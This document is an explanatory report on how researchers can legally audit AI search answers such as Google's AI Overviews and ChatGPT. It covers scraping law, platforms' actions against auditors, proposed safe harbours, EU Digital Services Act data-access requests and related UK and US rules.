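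British researchers have more reason to worry about criminal law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans access that a person knows to be unauthorised, and it has no defence for research in the public interest. It is unclear whether ignoring a public website's terms is enough to break the Act. EU rules require member states to criminalise unauthorised access that breaches a security measure, but let them exempt minor cases. The EU also gives some researchers a right to demand data from large search engines, which, when it works, removes the need to collect the data without permission.

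### What companies have done to auditors

Facebook has acted against researchers without going to court. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University launched Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. That October, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's library of adverts.

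Facebook gave privacy as the reason. It said the extension collected information about people who had not installed it, and cited its privacy order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The researchers answered that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and recommended the extension. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

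AlgorithmWatch, which later audited Bing Chat, abandoned an audit of Instagram in the same summer. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension, and early results suggested Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook complained that the project broke its terms and the GDPR, because the extension also read posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement" and that it couldn't risk a lawsuit against a company of that size, so it ended the project and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

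X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, in July 2023, after the Center published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the Center had scraped posts and used another organisation's login to a data service, and it sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was really trying to punish the Center for its speech, and X appealed. At least in that court, a company can't use a scraping claim to recover money it lost because people read a critical report. The ruling is encouraging for auditors, but the Center still had to spend months defending itself.

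### Are the companies' reasons good ones?

Privacy is a serious reason to restrict data collection on social media. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a university researcher collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. Privacy is a much weaker reason to stop researchers from saving overviews in a signed-out browser, because those overviews contain only what Google would show to anyone.

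Google can fairly complain about the load SerpApi puts on its servers. Even 200 million searches a day would be more than 1% of Google's traffic, and Google earns nothing from automated searches. In 2000 a US court stopped a price-comparison site from scraping eBay, where it made about 1.5% of all requests. Audits add far less load. Xu and colleagues ran about 1,400 searches a day, or roughly one in every 10 million that Google handles.

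Google's remaining reason is licensed content. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, DeLaine Prado (2025), Google's general counsel, accuses SerpApi of reselling content that Google licenses and of overriding websites' choices about who may use their pages. An auditor doesn't resell anything, but publishing complete results pages might give away licensed photographs. Publishing only the answers, links and grades would avoid most of that risk. Meredith Rose of the non-profit Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner", because to win, it must stress how much of other people's copyrighted work its results contain.

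### A safe harbour for research

A safe harbour is a promise, in a law or in a company's terms, that researchers who follow certain rules won't face legal action. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to its terms to protect journalists and researchers who collect public data automatically or use temporary research accounts. Facebook did not add one, and in 2021 it closed the New York University accounts.

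The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2022, would create a statutory safe harbour for researchers and journalists. It would protect those who met privacy conditions from lawsuits over collecting public information from large platforms. Congress has not passed it, and it might not cover Google Search because it was written for services where users post content for one another.

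In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to sue over good-faith safety research and not to close the accounts of people doing it. The second commitment matters because a company can close an account without going to court. The US Copyright Office also refused that year to exempt research into bias and other faults in generative AI from section 1201, largely because it thought that researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

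The main objection to all these plans is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. The academic in the Cambridge Analytica case had a real university post, so checking credentials would not have stopped the data from leaking. It would be more useful to restrict what people do with the data, through limits on the number of searches, a ban on resale and an ethics review. But strict conditions tend to exclude journalists and small non-profits, who often have no ethics board. If the company decides who qualifies, it can turn away its critics, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent reviewers decide instead.

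A safe harbour would stop Google from suing auditors for running automated searches, but it would not oblige Google to return any results, so auditors would still have to get past SearchGuard.

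## What data can researchers legally demand from search companies?

In the European Union, researchers can make Google supply some data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) lets them ask a company for data that is already public on its service. Article 40(4) lets them ask a national regulator to require the company to hand over data that only its own staff can see. Both apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

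The research has to concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. The Act's list covers illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public debate, and harm to public health or children. "How often are AI Overviews wrong?" is probably too general, but "How often do AI Overviews give wrong advice about medicines?" would fit under public health. Applicants can live anywhere, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, so a team in Boston can use the Act to study how overviews affect Germans but not how they affect Americans.

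### Public data

Academics and non-profit researchers apply directly to the company for public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. An AI overview that anyone can open without logging in looks like public data, unlike a ChatGPT answer inside someone's account. But companies and researchers still disagree about what counts as public, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a September keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

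In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading users with its blue ticks, running a poor archive of adverts and obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed application reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data independently. The Commission's decision states that companies can't use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. That should help European auditors whose work breaks a search engine's terms of service, but it is less clear whether the same reasoning covers technical barriers such as Google's SearchGuard.

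Companies other than X also made access difficult. In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a non-profit that studies online political debate, complained that TikTok let groups like it analyse data only in a restrictive "clean room". It also found that most companies' application forms are designed for academic projects with fixed dates and a detailed method, which may effectively exclude journalists.

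Researchers can also sue, though a court may rule too late. According to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, Democracy Reporting International applied to X in April 2024 for data on debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and the group sued in February 2025, the month of the election. A court ruled that X should have granted access. X then refused a request about Hungary's election, and the group had to go to court again.

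### One application, from question to data

The Article 40(4) route opened in late October 2025, and AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests that week. It believes that overviews keep readers away from news sites and so threaten media pluralism, which the Act protects as a fundamental right. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the overview. Agarwal and Sen later measured this for 1,065 Americans, but Google could count it for all its users.

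An applicant first has to show that public data can't answer the question. That is easy here, because a results page shows the links but not how many people clicked them. The applicant must then meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator, and it handles most of these requests because most of the large companies have their EU base in Ireland. The researchers must:

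1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who pays for the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need the data and the period requested;
6. study a systemic risk in the EU or what a company does about it;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

The fourth condition can take a lot of work to meet. If AlgorithmWatch wanted individuals' search histories, it would probably need a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to those people and how to reduce them. Weekly totals of searches, overviews and clicks would answer most of the question, and they would contain no personal data if each total covered enough people.

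AlgorithmWatch could apply through the regulator in its own country, Germany, or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Either way, Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision and has 80 working days to do so. If it approves the application, it sends Google a "reasoned request". Google then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because handing them over would create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. Google must also suggest an alternative. For example, it might call its exact click rates a trade secret and offer rounded ones. The regulator could reasonably accept that, because rates rounded to the nearest tenth would still show a fall like the one Agarwal and Sen found, from 0.61 clicks per search to 0.38.

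The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the objection. Matheson, an Irish law firm, lists mediation and a court appeal as further ways for the company to object. Even without these, and if everyone met the deadlines, the decisions alone would take nearly five months.

### No data after a year

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application website opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full-time at two universities, they hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts.

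The team had some experience, since two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process. They now advise treating the application as a legal procedure rather than a grant proposal, and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. But small non-profits seldom have lawyers and security staff to spare, so the burden will fall hardest on some of the groups that audit search engines.

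Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In Germany, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports. Weller said in the September keynote that regulators had not yet approved any applications, and no approval seems to have been publicly reported since.

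Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study AI overviews. AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook an application for an approval.

It would be too early to blame Google for the lack of results. If regulators have approved nothing, no search company has yet had to answer a reasoned request, and nobody knows how often companies will object or how regulators will treat trade secret claims.

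### What to ask for

Companies have to publish catalogues of the data that researchers can request, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Applicants therefore have to guess what search companies store. Several disputes about AI search answers would be much easier to settle with records that a company like Google almost certainly keeps:

| Data | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Trigger logs, recording when the system showed, withheld or removed an answer, and why | Whether Google dropped a rule against Covid answers in 2025, and whether it treats political parties alike |
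| Frequencies of searches, by topic and wording | How to weight a query sample |
| Internal quality ratings, with the grading rules | How often answers to real searches are wrong |
| Tests of feature changes | What people do differently when they see an answer |
| Dates of model and policy changes | Whether a new model or a new rule explains a sudden change in the answers |

The first two requests could be small. Suppose researchers asked for the number of searches and the number of overviews in each of 19 topics, in each of the 27 EU countries, for each week of a year. The table would have 26,676 rows and contain no individual searches. It would replace outsiders' conflicting estimates of how often overviews appear, at least in the EU. Data on individual searches would be more useful for finding rare harms, but far riskier to release, as AOL's release of search logs showed in 2006.

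Google's internal ratings need more care because Google chooses the graders and writes the grading rules. Researchers should ask for the scores and a random sample of the graded answers. Independent experts could then regrade a few hundred answers and use prediction-powered inference to correct Google's overall rate, as they would for an AI judge.

Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what the groups do. The Commission's detailed rules for Article 40(4) list the results of these tests among the data researchers can request. A test that hid overviews from some users would be a much larger version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment. It would still be too small to count rare injuries, since the experiment described earlier would need most of Google Search's 364 million monthly users in the EU. Google also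 doesn't know who was hurt, but its tests could show whether people who saw an overview were more likely to search for "chlorine gas symptoms" an hour later.

Companies have some room to resist these requests because the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that they use this gap to narrow the word to predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Researchers could use such numbers to measure trigger rates, but not to find out why Google withheld a particular answer, which might require the text of an internal rule.

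### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

Until August 2026, the European Commission had designated only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as very large online search engines. On 31 August it added ChatGPT, whose search function had averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, by OpenAI's own calculation (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method.

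The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the decision that this covers a chatbot, since a written summary is a format. That point is strong, but the word "intermediary" fits ChatGPT less well, because it normally describes a service that carries or stores other people's information, and ChatGPT writes its own sentences. *Searching for Answers* argues in response that ChatGPT stores what its users tell it, but many services do that without being search engines.

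*Between Search and Platform* (2026) offers another view, that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform because users can also build custom applications on it. The alternative was to designate ChatGPT as a very large online platform. The Next Web reports an argument against that label. The label carries legal protection for companies that host other people's material, so applying it would have implied that the model's output was somebody else's. That would have been hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling that an overview is Google's own statement.

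The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but it is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. According to The Next Web, a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Similarweb estimates that only 6.8% of US prompts get an answer with citations, so most conversations may not be covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and argue that the chat function could count as one. This seems sensible, since a person asking about medicines can't easily tell whether the reply came from the web or from the model's training.

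The extra duties will apply to OpenAI four months after notification, at about the end of December 2026. Researchers can then start requesting ChatGPT data under Article 40. They will wait longer for OpenAI's first risk assessment, because companies can delay publication until after their first yearly audit. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028.

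AI Overviews and AI Mode are covered by Google Search's designation, and Copilot's answers on Bing are covered by Bing's. Grok is covered where it is built into X. The Gemini app, the separate Copilot app, Claude and Perplexity have no designation of their own, so researchers have no Article 40 right to their data. The Gemini app has more than a billion users worldwide, so it may well have passed 45 million in the EU, and the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT seems to apply to it too.

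### Risk reports and paid audits

Designated companies must assess their own systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Ferrari (2025) reports in *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* that Google gave the Commission a special assessment of AI Overviews before their EU launch. Google's general risk report for 2025 also has a section on introducing AI Overviews. When AlgorithmWatch made its data request, it complained that the details of Google's assessments were "mysterious".

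Risk reports show which risks a company acknowledges. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that companies now discuss generative AI across every kind of harm, and that Google had added risks related to suicide and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. But the reports don't establish whether a service is safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not how many AI-generated videos it had. A search company could similarly report removing 10,000 dangerous answers without saying whether that was nearly all of them or one in a hundred.

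The Act also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. The company hires and pays the auditor, but the findings can still be unfavorable. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running and rejected its reasons for not checking visitors' ages. Google's auditor evidently had criticisms too, since Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations about how the company assesses risk.

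These auditors can see internal documents that outsiders can't, but they check whether Google has met its legal duties, such as assessing its risks diligently, rather than how often its answers are wrong. Google could pass with an overview error rate of 9%, as long as it had studied the errors and taken reasonable steps against them. The audits would be far more useful for judging the answers if auditors had to publish an error rate for a random sample of real searches.

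Regulators can demand more than researchers or paid auditors can, because they can order companies to explain their algorithms. In April 2026 AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode after a complaint from newspaper publishers (*Delibera n. 104/26/CONS*, 2026). The Commission might obtain the trigger logs that researchers want through an investigation, though companies can ask it to keep business secrets out of anything it publishes.

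### Search data for Google's rivals

Google is also under an order to share data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. The data covers what people search for, how Google ranks the results, and which results people see and click. *Rolling with the Punches* explains that the European Commission extended this requirement to AI chatbots, tied the price of the data to Google's added costs, and required audits of how recipients handle it. Google is appealing.

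Only companies that run search engines can apply for the data, so researchers gain nothing directly. The data would be ideal for building a query sample, especially since the Commission has moved away from removing searches just because few people made them. That rule would delete many of the obscure searches where planted content works best. The Commission now looks at the length of a search and at the names and other identifying details in it, but *Rolling with the Punches* warns that this method leaves some privacy weaknesses.

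The order could still help researchers indirectly. If Google can prepare search records safely enough for a competitor, it will have a harder time convincing the Irish regulator that a university can't be trusted with them. Weller made a similar complaint about platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to paying customers. A win for Google on appeal would weaken this argument, but it wouldn't affect researchers' separate rights under Article 40.

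### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has no working equivalent of Article 40. A 2025 law allows ministers to create one, but in September 2026 a government-funded taskforce still found "significant barriers" to research on social media (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Britain's competition regulator is requiring Google to report clicks from AI Overviews by users in Britain from 3 December 2026 (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). The figures go to website owners, not researchers. If enough publishers pooled theirs, researchers could estimate how much traffic overviews send to news sites, though not how many readers never click. A month before the deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about click reporting (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI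 Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*).

The United States has no federal law that gives researchers a general right to search companies' data, since Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Courts can force companies to disclose evidence, but only in a lawsuit and mostly to the other side. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He declined to let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI products, writing that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied that evidence, too late for the case.
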